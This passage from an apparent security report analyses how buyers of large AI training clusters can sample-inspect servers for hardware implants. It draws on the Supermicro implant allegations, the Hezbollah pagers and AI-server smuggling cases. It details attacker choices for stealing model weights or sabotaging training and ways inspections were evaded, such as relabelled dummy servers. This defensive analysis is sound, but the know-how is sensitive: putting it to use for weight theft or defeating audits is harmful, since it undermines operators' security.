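Some other machines give access to the whole model. Training software regularly saves the model to storage so that the run can restart after a failure. A storage server may hold only part of that saved copy, but a machine with permission to read the storage system can collect all of it. Management servers, which start jobs and hold passwords and keys, may have that permission or be able to grant it. Inference servers, which run the finished model for users, need no running statistics. At one byte per weight, the trillion-weight model takes up one terabyte and fits in a single eight-GPU server. For theft, k can therefore be 1 if the implant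 can read the data and get it out of the building.

The number of machines that must be altered varies more widely for sabotage. In most large training runs the servers work in step, so one that stalls can stop the others until staff replace it. A server that returns wrong results without reporting an error can corrupt the calculations of the rest. Disabling a tenth of the cluster by physically altering individual servers would mean altering 1,250 of them, and a random check of 29 would probably expose the tampering. Altering a single management server that can install firmware across the cluster might do the same damage.

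Gaining a foothold, meaning initial access from which to explore the network, can also require altering only one unit. The NSA explored the Syrian network after one beacon made contact. A careful attacker would alter a few extra units, since an implant may fail or a device may sit in a storeroom. If each altered unit independently has a 50% chance of working, altering four gives a 94% chance that at least one works.

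Uniform sampling, where every unit has the same chance of selection, works poorly when so few units are altered. A 5% sample finds a single altered unit at most 5% of the time. With four altered units and a perfect test, d is still only about 19%.

### Checking by role

An operator can improve on uniform sampling by dividing the fleet according to what each machine can reach. An illustrative cluster has 12,500 compute servers used for training, 1,000 switches, and 100 storage and management servers, for a total of 13,600 units. A uniform 5% sample would contain 680 units but, on average, only five of the storage and management servers.

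With the same 680 inspections, the operator could check all 100 and spread the other 580 at random over the remaining 13,500 units. Each of those units would then have a 4.3% chance of being selected, down from 5%. A larger programme could check the same 100, every switch and 5% of the compute servers, for 1,725 inspections in all. The table gives d for each plan, assuming a perfect test.

| Altered units | 680 chosen uniformly | 680 divided by role | 1,725 divided by role |
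|---|---|---|---|
| One storage or management server | 5% | 100% | 100% |
| One switch | 5% | 4.3% | 100% |
| One compute server | 5% | 4.3% | 5% |
| 16 compute servers | 56% | 50% | 56% |

The second plan closes the easiest route to the weights with almost no loss elsewhere. It also makes repeated checks practical when the test is imperfect. A second, independent check of the whole critical class takes only 100 more inspections, compared with 13,600 for the whole fleet.

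Switches are harder to classify. An altered switch could copy pieces of the model as they pass through it. If the servers encrypt that traffic, the switch can read much less, though it can still disrupt the run. An operator without such encryption has good reason to choose the third plan.

Dividing the fleet works only if the operator knows what each machine can reach. The NSA had studied its Syrian target and still didn't expect the backbone equipment to give it access to the mobile network. A cluster's operator has better information, but could make the same mistake about an old maintenance server with forgotten permissions. The management network that links the servers' BMCs is another possible weak point, because an attacker with an implant in any of the 12,500 compute servers might use it to reach the critical machines.

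Some training software also breaks the assumption that each server handles only its own slice of the model. It stores the weights in pieces but assembles every layer in turn on each server during the calculation, so one altered server could copy the whole model. The same problem arises when an operator switches a training cluster to inference, because every server may then hold a full copy. The critical class becomes 12,500 machines, and a 95% chance of finding one altered server again requires 11,875 inspections. Keeping the critical class small therefore depends first on network and software design.

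### If the attacker can't predict where a unit will go

An attacker in a warehouse may not know which job each machine will do. If so, the attacker would have to alter many units to be confident that one ended up in the right place, and the small values of k above would be too pessimistic.

The argument holds for the sliced model. The operator's software decides which server gets which slice long after delivery, so an attacker can't choose 16 servers that cover all 16 slices. If each altered server receives a random slice, the attacker needs about 54 altered servers on average to collect the full set. A 5% sample finds at least one of 54 altered servers about 94% of the time, compared with 56% for 16 servers. An attacker could wait for restarts to move slices between servers, but slices from different moments in training don't fit together exactly.

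An operator can create the same uncertainty on purpose. Suppose that, after delivery, the operator randomly picks 100 of the 12,500 identical compute servers to run the finished model. An attacker who alters one server before delivery has a 0.8% chance of it being picked. Altering about 87 gives an even chance that at least one is picked, but inspecting a random 5% of the servers would then find at least one altered server 99% of the time.

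The attacker's chance of success is highest with about 18 altered servers. All 18 escape the sample 40% of the time, and at least one lands among the chosen 100 about 13% of the time, so the attack succeeds only about 5% of the time. An attacker who knew which servers to alter would need only one, and it would escape the sample 95% of the time. These figures assume a perfect test and a buyer who stops the installation after finding an altered server.

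The benefit comes from combining the two measures. If inspectors can't recognise the alteration at all, the attacker can alter about 370 servers and have a 95% chance of success. Altering that many servers in secret is a lot of work, but the sample adds no risk for the attacker.

Random assignment has no effect if the attacker can use a machine in any position. Any server on the network may be enough for a foothold, and the implant can transmit details of its surroundings after installation, as the Syrian beacon did. Random assignment also doesn't hide a machine's type. Storage servers and switches usually have different model numbers from GPU servers, so the attacker can tell their general role from the box. Shuffling the 100 storage and management servers among themselves achieves little if the attacker could use any one of them.

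The assignment must also be random in practice. Integrators often deliver finished racks, with a planned position for each machine. Moving individual servers afterwards takes labour and risks damage. Moving whole racks is easier, but machines that travelled together stay together. If a contractor's installation plan lists serial numbers before shipment, anyone who obtains the plan can choose targets as though there were no shuffle.

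Anonymous purchasing tries to hide who is buying a machine rather than where it will be placed. Cisco's security chief, John Stewart, said in 2015 that the company shipped some equipment to addresses with no connection to the customer. According to The Register's *Cisco posts kit to empty houses to dodge NSA chop shops* (2015), Cisco did this for its most sensitive customers, in the hope that the NSA was intercepting only selected shipments. An interceptor would then "have to target all of them", according to a quotation in TheBlaze's *Computer equipment manufacturer has a very clever way of keeping the NSA* (2015). Stewart acknowledged in CIO's *To avoid NSA, Cisco gear gets delivered to strange addresses* that Cisco lost control of a box once a carrier had it, and that some risk would always remain.

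A false address wouldn't necessarily have stopped the NSA's second operation, because the agency had studied the target's purchasing and followed the order itself. It would be even less use for a whole AI cluster, because few organisations place orders that large. At Land Line's price of $3 million a rack, 100,000 GPUs in 72-GPU racks would cost about $4 billion. A buyer of AI servers who hid its name and used unrelated addresses might also look like a smuggler and attract the kind of attention that led US authorities to plant trackers.

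Anonymity is more practical for the 100 storage and management servers, if the operator can use models that many businesses buy. The operator could order them through a distributor, separately from the GPU servers, and take them from general stock. To reach them before the sale, an attacker would have to alter much of that stock, including machines that go to other customers. However, another company would then handle the servers, and the record of where they had been might be less complete.

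## Supermicro boards and Hezbollah's pagers: when a whole product line is said to be altered

An attacker who can't predict where a unit will go can instead alter the whole product line. That makes k large, which should make the attacker easy to catch. In the earlier table, 29 inspections were enough for d = 95% when one server in ten was altered. Bloomberg Businessweek reported such an attack on server boards in October 2018, but nobody has publicly produced an altered board. The evidence is much stronger for the attack on the pagers that exploded in Lebanon in September 2024. Their buyer had checked them beforehand and found nothing.

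### Bloomberg's report and the denials

Supermicro is a Californian company that sells servers and motherboards, the main circuit boards inside them. Bloomberg reported that Chinese agents had added chips the size of a grain of rice to some of its boards during manufacture. According to Bloomberg's report, as summarised in *The Big Hack Explained* (Mehta, Lu and colleagues, 2020), subcontractors in China fitted the chips and connected them to the BMC, and the boards reached almost 30 US companies. Amazon reportedly found them while examining Elemental, a video company it was about to buy, and Apple reportedly found others in 2015. The paper presents these claims as fact, but they come from Bloomberg, so it doesn't corroborate them.

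Bloomberg attributed the central claim to 17 unnamed people. Some specialists took the report seriously at first. Lawfare's *Bloomberg's Groundbreaking Report on a Chinese Supply-Chain Attack* could point to no earlier public case of foreign hardware tampering at the manufacturing stage.

The companies denied it in unusual detail. Apple (2018) stated that it had never found a malicious chip in any server, had never contacted the FBI about one and was under no gag order. Its best guess was that the reporters had confused the story with an infected driver on a single laboratory server in 2016. Amazon Web Services wrote in *Setting the Record Straight on Bloomberg BusinessWeek’s Erroneous Article* that it had commissioned only one outside security assessment of Elemental, and that the assessment identified no modified hardware. The US Department of Homeland Security said it had "no reason to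 doubt" the companies, according to Petersen's *DHS Releases Statement on Bloomberg Report on Alleged Server Hacking Incident* (2018).

A Bloomberg reporter said on television that Apple had discovered the chip through "a random spot check of some problematic servers", which Apple called completely untrue. Even if the check happened, servers picked because they were misbehaving are not a random sample, so finding the chip in them would be little help in estimating how many other servers carried it.

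Bloomberg stood by its story and its sources. In February 2021, the same reporters published a longer account, summarised by the trade publication DCD. They alleged that the US Department of Defense had found thousands of its servers sending data to China in 2010 because of hidden chips on Supermicro boards, and that the FBI began monitoring some of the company's employees in 2012. According to the account, officials left many of the servers alone to learn what the hackers wanted. Such secrecy would explain why the public never saw a chip, but it also makes the claim very hard to refute. Bloomberg didn't accuse Supermicro itself of wrongdoing.

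Supermicro (2021) called Bloomberg's new article a "mishmash" of old allegations and quoted the NSA as unable to confirm that the incident ever occurred. Hackett (2021), in *Bloomberg's 'big hack' sequel only raises more questions*, credits the reporters with new detail about the government's suspicions and accepts that some kind of espionage may have happened. But he sides with the security researcher Matt Tait, who wanted documents and argued that third- and fourth-hand accounts couldn't support so large a story against such blunt denials.

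Schneier (2018), in *That Bloomberg Supply-Chain-Hack Story*, argues that if someone had put chips on motherboards in large numbers, a photograph of one would already have appeared. This is an argument about sampling. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of a product line carried the chip, and that customers inspected 1,000 boards at random, with a 30% chance of recognising the chip on an altered board. The chance that they would all miss it is 0.997^1000, or about 5%. The argument is weaker if the altered boards went only to 30 chosen companies, because everyone else would have been inspecting clean boards.

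*Let's Check in on Supermicro, the Target of Bloomberg's 'The Big Hack'* (2023), by a long-standing critic of the story at Daring Fireball, pointed out that by May 2023 nobody had publicly produced one of the alleged chips. The denials are stronger evidence than Bloomberg's main claims, because named executives made them on the record, one in a letter to Congress, while the claims still rest on sources nobody else can question. It is harder to rule out that a smaller incident lay behind the story.

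### What Supermicro's audit tested

Supermicro hired an outside investigations firm soon after the first article and announced the result in a letter to customers on December 11, 2018. According to Supermicro (2018), the firm tested "a representative sample" of motherboards, including the type shown in Bloomberg's article, boards purchased by companies the article named, and more recent boards. After an examination and a range of functional tests, the firm found "absolutely no evidence of malicious hardware".

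A person familiar with the review told Reuters that Nardello & Co carried it out, and that the firm also examined software and design files and found no unauthorised components or outgoing signals (Menn, 2018, *Super Micro says review found no malicious chips in motherboards*).

Fleishman (2018), in *Super Micro Says Audit Found No Malicious Motherboard Components, Countering Report*, noted that Supermicro didn't release the report or name the firm, though customers could ask for more detail. The letter calls the sample "representative" but doesn't say how many boards were tested or how they were chosen. The selection method matters because a company picking boards to answer an accusation has an obvious interest in the outcome.

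Supermicro's letter refers to boards that the named companies had purchased, whereas Menn's source spoke of versions sold to Apple and Amazon. Testing a board of the same version from Supermicro's own shelves would provide good evidence of whether every board of that version had been altered. But if the attacker altered only boards on their way to Apple, the one on the shelf would be clean. Testing newer boards has a similar limitation, since an attacker active in 2014 might have stopped by 2018.

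Supermicro had the original design files for its boards, which gave the auditors a big advantage over a customer. Wood (2018), in *Much Ado About Hardware Implants*, written for the security firm NCC Group, explains that an implant added to a finished board may leave wiring that a trained inspector can spot. If the attacker changes the board's design before manufacture, the extra part looks as though it belongs there, and people without the original files would mostly miss it. Comparing the board with those files would fail only if the attacker had changed them too.

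Nobody outside Bloomberg's sources knew exactly what to look for. An Apple engineer quoted by Gizmodo complained that Apple received no chip or motherboard to examine. Without one, neither Apple nor Supermicro's auditors could measure the sensitivity, s, of their tests for the alleged implant.

### What a clean sample proves

Suppose the auditors had published how many boards they tested, chosen them at random and used a test that never misses an alteration. If a share p of the product line is altered, the chance that all n tested boards are clean is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%, because any larger share would produce a clean sample less than 5% of the time.

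To find the bound, set (1 − p)^n = 0.05 and take logarithms, which gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

This is the earlier rule for choosing a sample size, applied in reverse. A clean sample of 300 boards is therefore compatible with an altered share of up to 1%. If the product line had a million boards, up to 10,000 could be altered.

With an imperfect test, checking a random board finds an alteration with probability p × s instead of p, and the bound rises to about 3/(n × s). The table gives more exact values.

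| Boards tested, all clean | Upper bound, s = 1 | Upper bound, s = 0.5 | Upper bound, s = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 52% | none |
| 30 | 9.5% | 19% | 95% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 2.0% | 10% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1.0% |

Supermicro's letter doesn't give enough information to choose a row or column of the table. If the auditors tested 30 boards with a method that recognises one implant in ten, their clean result would be compatible with implants on nearly every board. If they tested 3,000 with a very good method, a clean result would almost rule out mass compromise. The table applies only if they chose the boards at random.

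The probability that the altered share is below 1% depends on both the sample and how likely tampering seemed beforehand, which Bayes' rule combines. The bound therefore doesn't mean that this probability is 95%. Suppose, for illustration, that a buyer initially sees a 20% chance that someone altered 1% of the boards and an 80% chance that all are clean. Out of 1,000 such product lines, 200 would be tampered with, and a perfect test of 300 random boards would find no altered boards in about 10 of those 200. The other 800 would always test clean. After a clean sample, the probability of tampering is therefore 10 out of 810, or about 1.2%.

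The same sample is far less reassuring about a targeted attack. If only 0.04% of the boards are altered (equivalent to five servers in a delivery of 12,500), about 177 of the 200 tampered lines would pass, and the buyer's suspicion would fall only from 20% to 18%.

### The pagers

Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group and political party, used pagers because, unlike mobile phones, they don't expose their owners to location tracking. On September 17, 2024, pagers that the group had handed out exploded across Lebanon. A senior Lebanese security source told Reuters that Israel's intelligence service, Mossad, had modified them "at the production level", and that 3,000 exploded after receiving a coded message. According to KVIA, Lebanon told the UN Security Council that foreign entities had planted explosives in the devices before they entered the country.

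Hezbollah members had checked the pagers by carrying them through airports to see whether they would set off alarms, according to sources in Reuters' *Hezbollah handed out pagers hours before blasts, even after checks*. This was part of a routine search of equipment for explosives or surveillance devices, and nobody had a particular suspicion about the pagers. Reuters later reported that Hezbollah put them through airport security scanners on receiving them in February 2024 and found nothing suspicious. The first report dates the checks from 2022, which may mean that there were several deliveries.

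The scanners apparently found nothing because the people who altered the pagers had prepared for scanning. A Lebanese source told Reuters that X-rays could not detect the change, in a report republished by Khaleej Times as *How Israel’s bulky pager fooled Hezbollah* (2024). Someone had also created a false online history for the product, so a buyer who researched the model would have found reassuring material. If the model never existed in an unaltered form, there was also no genuine one to compare it with.

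These accounts come largely from anonymous sources. Some are close to the side that missed the alteration, which gives them a reason to call it undetectable. In Reuters' first report, the sources didn't specify the type of scanner, so a different method might have worked. But the reports agree that Hezbollah did check the pagers and that its checks failed.

Hezbollah was still distributing pagers hours before the explosions. By the next day, it had good reason to be suspicious and was screening its walkie-talkies, but some exploded during the screening, as The Times of Israel's *Hezbollah was still distributing pagers hours before Tuesday blast* (2024) reported.

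### When every inspection misses

If every unit in a delivery is altered (k = N), inspecting any one of them is enough, provided the test can reveal the change. If it can't, putting all the pagers through the same scanner won't reveal it either.

The formula for d used so far is badly wrong here because it assumes misses are independent. For k = N it becomes 1 − (1 − s)^n, which approaches 100% as n grows for any s above zero. But the misses were correlated, because the pagers all shared whatever made the first one pass.

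Suppose that, as far as an inspector knows, a method is equally likely to work or not work on an attacker's alteration. If it works, it detects 80% of altered units, and if it doesn't, it detects none, so s averages 0.4. The table compares this with a method that detects each altered unit independently 40% of the time, assuming in both cases that every unit is altered.

| Units inspected, n | d if misses are independent | d if the method may have a blind spot |
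|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 3 | 78% | 49.6% |
| 10 | 99.4% | 50% |
| 12,500 | over 99.9% | 50% |

A larger sample removes the misses that come from carelessness or bad luck, but not those caused by the blind spot, so d stays at 50% however many units the inspector examines. The direct way to measure s is to plant altered units among the rest, but this measures sensitivity only to the alterations the testers thought of, and the attacker may have thought of another.

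A clean sample of motherboards also proves less if the test has a blind spot. In the Bayesian example, suppose there is an even chance that the test can't detect the alteration at all. The sample will then be clean for 100 of the 200 tampered product lines and for about five of the other 100. A clean sample therefore lowers the buyer's suspicion from 20% to 12%, instead of to 1.2%. Testing 3,000 boards rather than 300 would lower it only to 11%.

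### Several tests on a few units

Inspectors can get around a blind spot by adding a test that works differently. If each of four methods has an independent, even chance of being able to reveal the alteration, the chance that none of them can is one in sixteen. With the same 80% recognition rate as before, examining three units by all four methods, 12 examinations in total, gives d of about 94% when every unit is altered. Applying one method to all 12,500 servers would give 50%.

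Mehta and colleagues compare the usual tests for circuit boards, and their comparison shows which ones share a weakness.

| Test | How it works | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| In-circuit test | Probes measure electrical values at points on the finished board | Changes that don't affect those points |
| Boundary scan | A built-in test port checks chips and connections | Changes that don't affect the tested points |
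| Functional test | A tester supplies normal inputs and measures the outputs | Changes outside the tested functions |
| Bare-board test | A meter checks connections before anyone fits components | Anything added during assembly |
| Imaging | Cameras, X-rays and other methods produce images to compare with the design | Whether the board behaves correctly |

An implant placed away from the tested points could pass both an in-circuit test and a boundary scan. A functional test and an X-ray have much less in common. Different kinds of imaging can also complement one another, because X-rays can't identify components on their own but an optical microscope can show their labels. Mehta and colleagues think imaging with several methods could detect every type of implant, but this is their hope for a developing technique that they work on themselves rather than a measured value of s.

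Network monitoring checks every connected server for signs of an implant's activity. Apple (2018) wrote to Congress that its tools continuously scanned for the kind of outbound connection Bloomberg had described and found none. Wood agrees that a large, well-run organisation would probably catch such traffic immediately, but warns that an implant could stay silent until it receives a particular signal, and monitoring would find nothing until then.

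Supermicro's auditors likewise examined boards physically, ran functional tests, and reviewed software and design files. Using several methods gives more assurance that the whole product line was not altered than checking more boards would have, but Supermicro did not publish enough to quantify that assurance.

Using more tests on each server means examining fewer servers for the same effort, which is a poor choice if the attacker altered only a few. Suppose the buyer of 12,500 servers can carry out 1,200 examinations. It can apply one method to 1,200 servers, or four methods to 300. For simplicity, assume again that each method has an even chance of being able to reveal the alteration, but now that a method able to reveal it does so in every altered server it examines.

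| Altered servers, k | d with one method on 1,200 servers | d with four methods on 300 servers |
|---|---|---|
| 12,500 | 50% | 94% |
| 125 | 50% | 89% |
| 5 | 20% | 11% |
| 1 | 5% | 2% |

The two plans are about equal at k = 30. When k is higher, the sample of 300 is likely to contain an altered server, and the main risk is that inspectors won't recognise it. Extra tests are mostly wasted when k is lower, because the inspectors will probably never open an altered server. A buyer worried about both kinds of attack could run a cheap check on many servers and every available test on a few chosen at random.

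These figures are too optimistic if the methods aren't independent. An attacker who knows the buyer's four tests can prepare for all of them, as the people who altered the pagers appear to have done for X-rays. Keeping one test secret, or changing it between deliveries, makes that preparation harder.

Wood recommends that manufacturers carry out random audits, with optical and X-ray inspection, precise weighing, radio measurements and chemical analysis. He advises customers against a detailed forensic search of hardware that shows no symptoms, because it would cost too much and probably be inconclusive. This objection is strongest for a customer without design files, who may find an unfamiliar component and have no way to tell whether it belongs there. A buyer of 12,500 servers may have enough bargaining power to obtain those files under a confidentiality agreement, and would need them for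 only a few machines.

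## Swapped AI servers in smuggling cases: whether the inspector sees the real fleet

The calculations so far assume that the inspector's list includes every machine and that the server inspected is the one randomly selected. US prosecutors allege that a group smuggling AI servers to China tried to get past a company audit and a government inspection by filling a warehouse with imitation servers. If the prosecutors are right, the inspectors' samples contained none of the real servers.

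### The dummy servers

The United States requires a licence to export advanced AI servers to China but not to Malaysia or Singapore, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California man’s smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026). A smuggler can therefore name a buyer in Malaysia or Singapore and then ship the servers on to China. To catch this, the US Department of Commerce runs end-use checks, in which an officer visits the buyer and looks for the servers. Manufacturers also audit their own customers.

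In March 2026, prosecutors in New York announced charges against three men linked to Supermicro. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded the company, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang worked in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was a contractor whom prosecutors call a "fixer". The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, posing as their final user, and had servers repacked in unmarked boxes for China. The only specific figure the release gives for diverted servers is at least $510 million, for a few weeks in spring 2025, though news reports often treat the whole $2.5 billion as diverted.

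The defendants allegedly staged thousands of "dummy" servers, non-working physical replicas, where the company was supposed to be storing its purchases. The manufacturer audited one rented warehouse in August 2025. Some of the same dummies later appeared at a warehouse for a Commerce Department inspection. Before that inspection, Sun and another broker allegedly unpacked them, used a hair dryer to move labels and serial number stickers onto the dummies and their boxes, and repacked them in the manufacturer's packaging. Surveillance cameras recorded the work. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* dates the staging to December 2025 and adds that, according to the indictment, Sun made false statements to the Commerce officer.

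Patel (2026), in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, says that real servers and decoys swapped identities. The Justice Department's account describes labels being put on the decoys but does not mention real servers being given the decoys' identities.

The table compares this case with three other prosecutions, which involve different deceptions. Its sources are the Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026), federal agent Fox's affidavit in *Criminal Complaint* (2025), and a report by Fortune (2025).

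| Case | Alleged deception | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Liaw, Chang and Sun, New York | Dummy servers shown to a company audit and a government inspection | Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026. Liaw has pleaded not guilty. Chang has not appeared in court. |
| Greg Lui, California | False end customers, with servers shipped on from Malaysia and Singapore | Arrested October 1, 2026, on three counts |
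| Benlin Yuan, Texas | A network that he allegedly joined put a fake brand on Nvidia GPUs and misdescribed them in export records | Charged by complaint on November 28, 2025 |
| Four men accused of shipping chips from Alabama | Chips routed to China through Malaysia and Thailand | Arrested in November 2025 |

Sun pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracy to obstruct justice, which was not among the charges announced in March. His plea is much stronger evidence of his role than an indictment, but it doesn't establish every detail of the scheme or anything about Liaw. *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sun will be sentenced in September 2027. Patel reports that Liaw's trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027, though a court record would be better evidence for the date. Supermicro is not a defendant, and said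 in August that its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme.

### Why a bigger sample would not have helped

If every server in the warehouse was a dummy, properly examining one would have revealed the swap. If only half were dummies, a random sample of five servers would have included at least one dummy 97% of the time. The dummies didn't work, so an inspector could have exposed them by trying to switch them on. Checking serial numbers has a sensitivity, s, close to zero against a replica with the right sticker, and reading more stickers doesn't raise it.

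The alleged scheme also interfered with the inspectors. Scannell's *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion in Nvidia AI* quotes the indictment's claim that one auditor was "off-site enjoying entertainment paid for" by the front company, while Sun supplied photographs and videos of the staged servers. An audit conducted this way covers only the servers that the inspected party chooses to show.

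The manufacturer's compliance staff were suspicious enough to hold shipments and begin audits. According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), the indictment alleges that Liaw and Chang worked to remove the holds. Chang also allegedly helped the front company manage the auditors' access and arranged for a "friendly" auditor. The Wire China's *Inside Job* (2026) reports that the customer accounted for one in every 20 dollars that Supermicro earned from 2024 to 2025. A sales department with that much at stake shouldn't be able to choose the auditor.

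In an export check, the owner of the machines may be the one deceiving the inspector. The owner controls the building and the records, and needs the inspector to believe that absent machines are present. Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem, discussed in a later section. A laboratory checking its own deliveries also controls the building, but it wants to know the truth. Anyone deceiving it would be a supplier, a carrier or an insider, and would need the altered machines to reach the racks.

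A smuggler shows the inspector a fake in place of a real server. Someone planting implants would instead show a clean, working server in place of an altered one, so switching it on would not reveal the swap.

### Units missing from the list

The sampling frame is the complete list of real units from which the inspector draws the sample. Suppose the list for a delivery of 12,500 servers leaves out 1,250 of them (10%), including all five altered servers. The inspector can draw only from the 11,250 listed servers, none of which is altered, so the detection probability d is zero at any sample size n. A sample of about 5,070 would appear to give d = 95%, but even opening all 11,250 listed servers would not find an altered one.

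A 10% gap does this much damage only because all the altered servers are in it. If clerical errors had left out servers at random, each altered server would have a 90% chance of being on the list, and opening every listed server would find at least one of the five more than 99.99% of the time. The earlier formula would still work for smaller samples, provided the inspector used the true N of 12,500. But omissions probably aren't random. Spares in a storeroom, machines back from repair and late additions from a second supplier are easy to leave off a list, and more people may have handled them than the rest.

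An inspector can check for machines missing from the list by picking occupied rack positions at random, reading the serial number of the machine in each and looking for it on the list. If 10% of the machines are unlisted, checking 29 positions gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only five machines are unlisted, the same chance requires checking 5,634 positions, and scanning every label in the building is simpler. This method covers only machines in the racks, so the inspector must search the storerooms too.

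The other remedy is reconciliation, which means comparing records that different parties keep. The manufacturer's shipping file, the carrier's receipts, a scan at the loading dock and a scan of the management network should all list the same machines. Two incomplete records can also be used to estimate how many machines both have missed. Suppose the dock scan and the network scan each list 12,000 servers, with 11,520 appearing on both. The network scan has found 96% of the servers on the dock's list. If it found the same share of all servers, the true total is 12,500. The two scans cover 12,480 between them, so about 20 servers are on neither. The estimate depends on the two scans missing servers independently, so it fails if somebody has deliberately kept a server off both.

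Shipping records don't show where goods go after the journey they cover. In the Lui case, according to the Los Angeles Times, a packing list showed 27 servers going from the Los Angeles area to Kuala Lumpur. Soon afterwards, an alleged co-conspirator emailed a Malaysian official that all 27 had gone to China. The packing list may still have been accurate about the first journey. Descriptions of the goods can also be false. In the Texas case, a search of export records for GPUs would have missed the shipments that the network allegedly declared as "adapters" and "contactor controllers".

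Power records are harder to forge if they come from the electricity supplier. If, for illustration, each working server draws 10 kilowatts, the full fleet uses 125 megawatts. Of that, 1,250 unlisted servers would use 12.5 megawatts, which should be obvious. Five unlisted servers would use 50 kilowatts, or 0.04% of the total, which is too little to distinguish from ordinary variation. Meters on individual outlets could still show that a socket is powering an unlisted machine, but they can't detect servers that are unplugged or in storage.

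In the New York case, the front company claimed to be storing its purchases in warehouses. The indictment also alleges that Chang helped produce false leases to suggest that the company had enough data-centre space for the servers. An auditor who asked for the leases was right to check the space, but should have checked with the landlord or the electricity supplier instead of the customer.

### A substitute for the selected unit

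A substitution could look like an ordinary delivery problem at a laboratory's loading dock. The supplier might report that a server selected for inspection arrived damaged and send another, or a warehouse worker might be unable to find one and bring the next on the list.

A few such exchanges can make even a very large sample ineffective. The earlier plan of opening 5,634 of the 12,500 servers gives d = 95% if five are altered and the test is perfect. But if an insider knows which five they are and can exchange up to three selected servers for clean ones, the inspection succeeds only if the sample includes at least four of the five, and d falls to about 13%. Three missing or damaged servers out of 5,634 would hardly attract attention.

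The inspector should never accept a replacement for a selected server. If the server is damaged, the inspector opens it anyway, and if it is missing, its inspection has failed until somebody finds it. The inspector also needs to take custody of each server as soon as it is selected, and to confirm after the inspection that the same server goes into the rack. Otherwise, an insider could present a clean server for inspection and install the altered one later.

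Labels are a weak way to maintain that link. In the New York case, the expected serial numbers were allegedly on imitation machines. In the Texas case, Fox describes workers at a New Jersey warehouse covering real Nvidia GPUs with labels from "Sandkyan", apparently a fake company. The people trying to obtain those GPUs also wanted more than a label. After US agents seized the shipment, one alleged conspirator offered $1 million for its release, but only after an inspection, and Yuan allegedly helped arrange six inspectors.

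A cryptographic check of device identity (see the section on repairs) is harder to fool than a label because the device must prove that it holds a secret key. A non-working dummy would fail, but as with other attestation, a genuine GPU in an altered chassis would still pass. A working substitute with a network connection might also relay the check to the real device elsewhere and return its answer, so the inspector should disconnect the server from outside networks first.

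### Advance knowledge of the selection

An attacker who learns the selection before altering any servers can leave the selected ones alone, so d is zero for any sample smaller than the whole fleet. An attacker who learns it later, but before the inspection, may still have time to exchange a server or remove an implant.

Choosing the sample after delivery largely solves this problem for suppliers and carriers, because they no longer have access to the machines. Inspection at the factory is much weaker, because anyone watching learns which servers the inspector opened and can alter any of the servers before they ship, even those that passed. A buyer might still inspect at the factory to find faults early, but should draw a new sample when the servers arrive.

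Insiders remain a problem after delivery. The laboratory should finalize the list of servers before generating the random numbers, since someone who saw the numbers first could reorder the list to control which servers are selected. Two people from different teams can run the draw together and collect the selected servers immediately. If the selection sits in a shared work queue overnight, warehouse staff would have time to swap those servers. Two colluding insiders could still defeat the procedure.

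Export inspectors usually have to travel to the machines, and the owner has to let them in. The December preparations suggest that the group knew an inspection was coming. If relabelling a dummy took five minutes, for example, preparing 3,000 would take 250 hours. Two people with one eight-hour day's notice could relabel only 192 dummies. An inspector who chose serial numbers from the manufacturer's sales records on arrival would probably pick some that weren't yet on a dummy.

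Short notice is less useful if the group already has a labelled dummy for every missing server. Dummies take time to make, but the group could reuse them at the next visit, and some of the dummies in the New York case had allegedly already been used in the August audit. The inspector would have to test the selected servers as well as choose them without warning.

Some US lawmakers have proposed requiring location-tracking technology in advanced chips, although industry leaders doubt that it would fully stop the smuggling, according to Jacobs in *A Supermicro co-founder is accused of smuggling $2.5B in AI servers*. Tracking might reveal that a server supposedly in Southeast Asia was in China, but it would do little for a laboratory worried about implants, because an altered server would still be in its expected location.

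## Building a 100,000-GPU cluster in four months: the time and cost of inspection

A buyer with an accurate list and an honest random draw still has to fit the inspections into a construction schedule. That schedule was very tight for Colossus, the cluster that Elon Musk's company xAI built in Memphis, Tennessee, in 2024. Fortune (2024) quotes Musk's announcement that the cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs was online and had taken 122 days "from start to finish". NVIDIA's press release (2024) gives the same figures and adds that training began 19 days after the first rack arrived.

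Both companies had an interest in making the build sound fast. *Inside the 100K GPU xAI Colossus Cluster that Supermicro Helped Build* (Kennedy, 2024) gives their account some support, although Supermicro sponsored the article. Kennedy visited during construction and again when about 100,000 GPUs were running. xAI also had a head start because it used a former appliance factory, according to Introl's *xAI's Memphis Colossus*.

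### How many units arrive each day

At eight GPUs per server, Colossus had 12,500 servers, the same number as the delivery in the earlier examples. That averages about 102 servers a day over the whole build, or about 658 a day if they all arrived in the 19 days between the first rack and the start of training.

The real rate was probably between the two. Racks can't go into a hall that isn't ready, so 102 servers a day is probably too low. But the higher rate assumes that every GPU was in place when training began, which Nvidia doesn't claim. Kennedy describes four halls of 25,000 GPUs, and xAI could have started training in one while crews filled the others. If crews filled the first hall in 19 days, they would have installed about 164 servers a day.

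xAI has since built faster. According to xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute*, the company doubled Colossus to 200,000 GPUs in another 92 days. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* uses satellite images and company filings to follow a second Memphis site, which gained at least 330,000 GPUs between images taken in January and June 2026. The table assumes that these GPUs sit in 72-GPU racks, with four to a compute tray. The images show when power and cooling looked ready, so the last row is only a rough rate.

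| Build | Days | GPUs per day | Units per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus, whole build | 122 | 820 | 102 servers |
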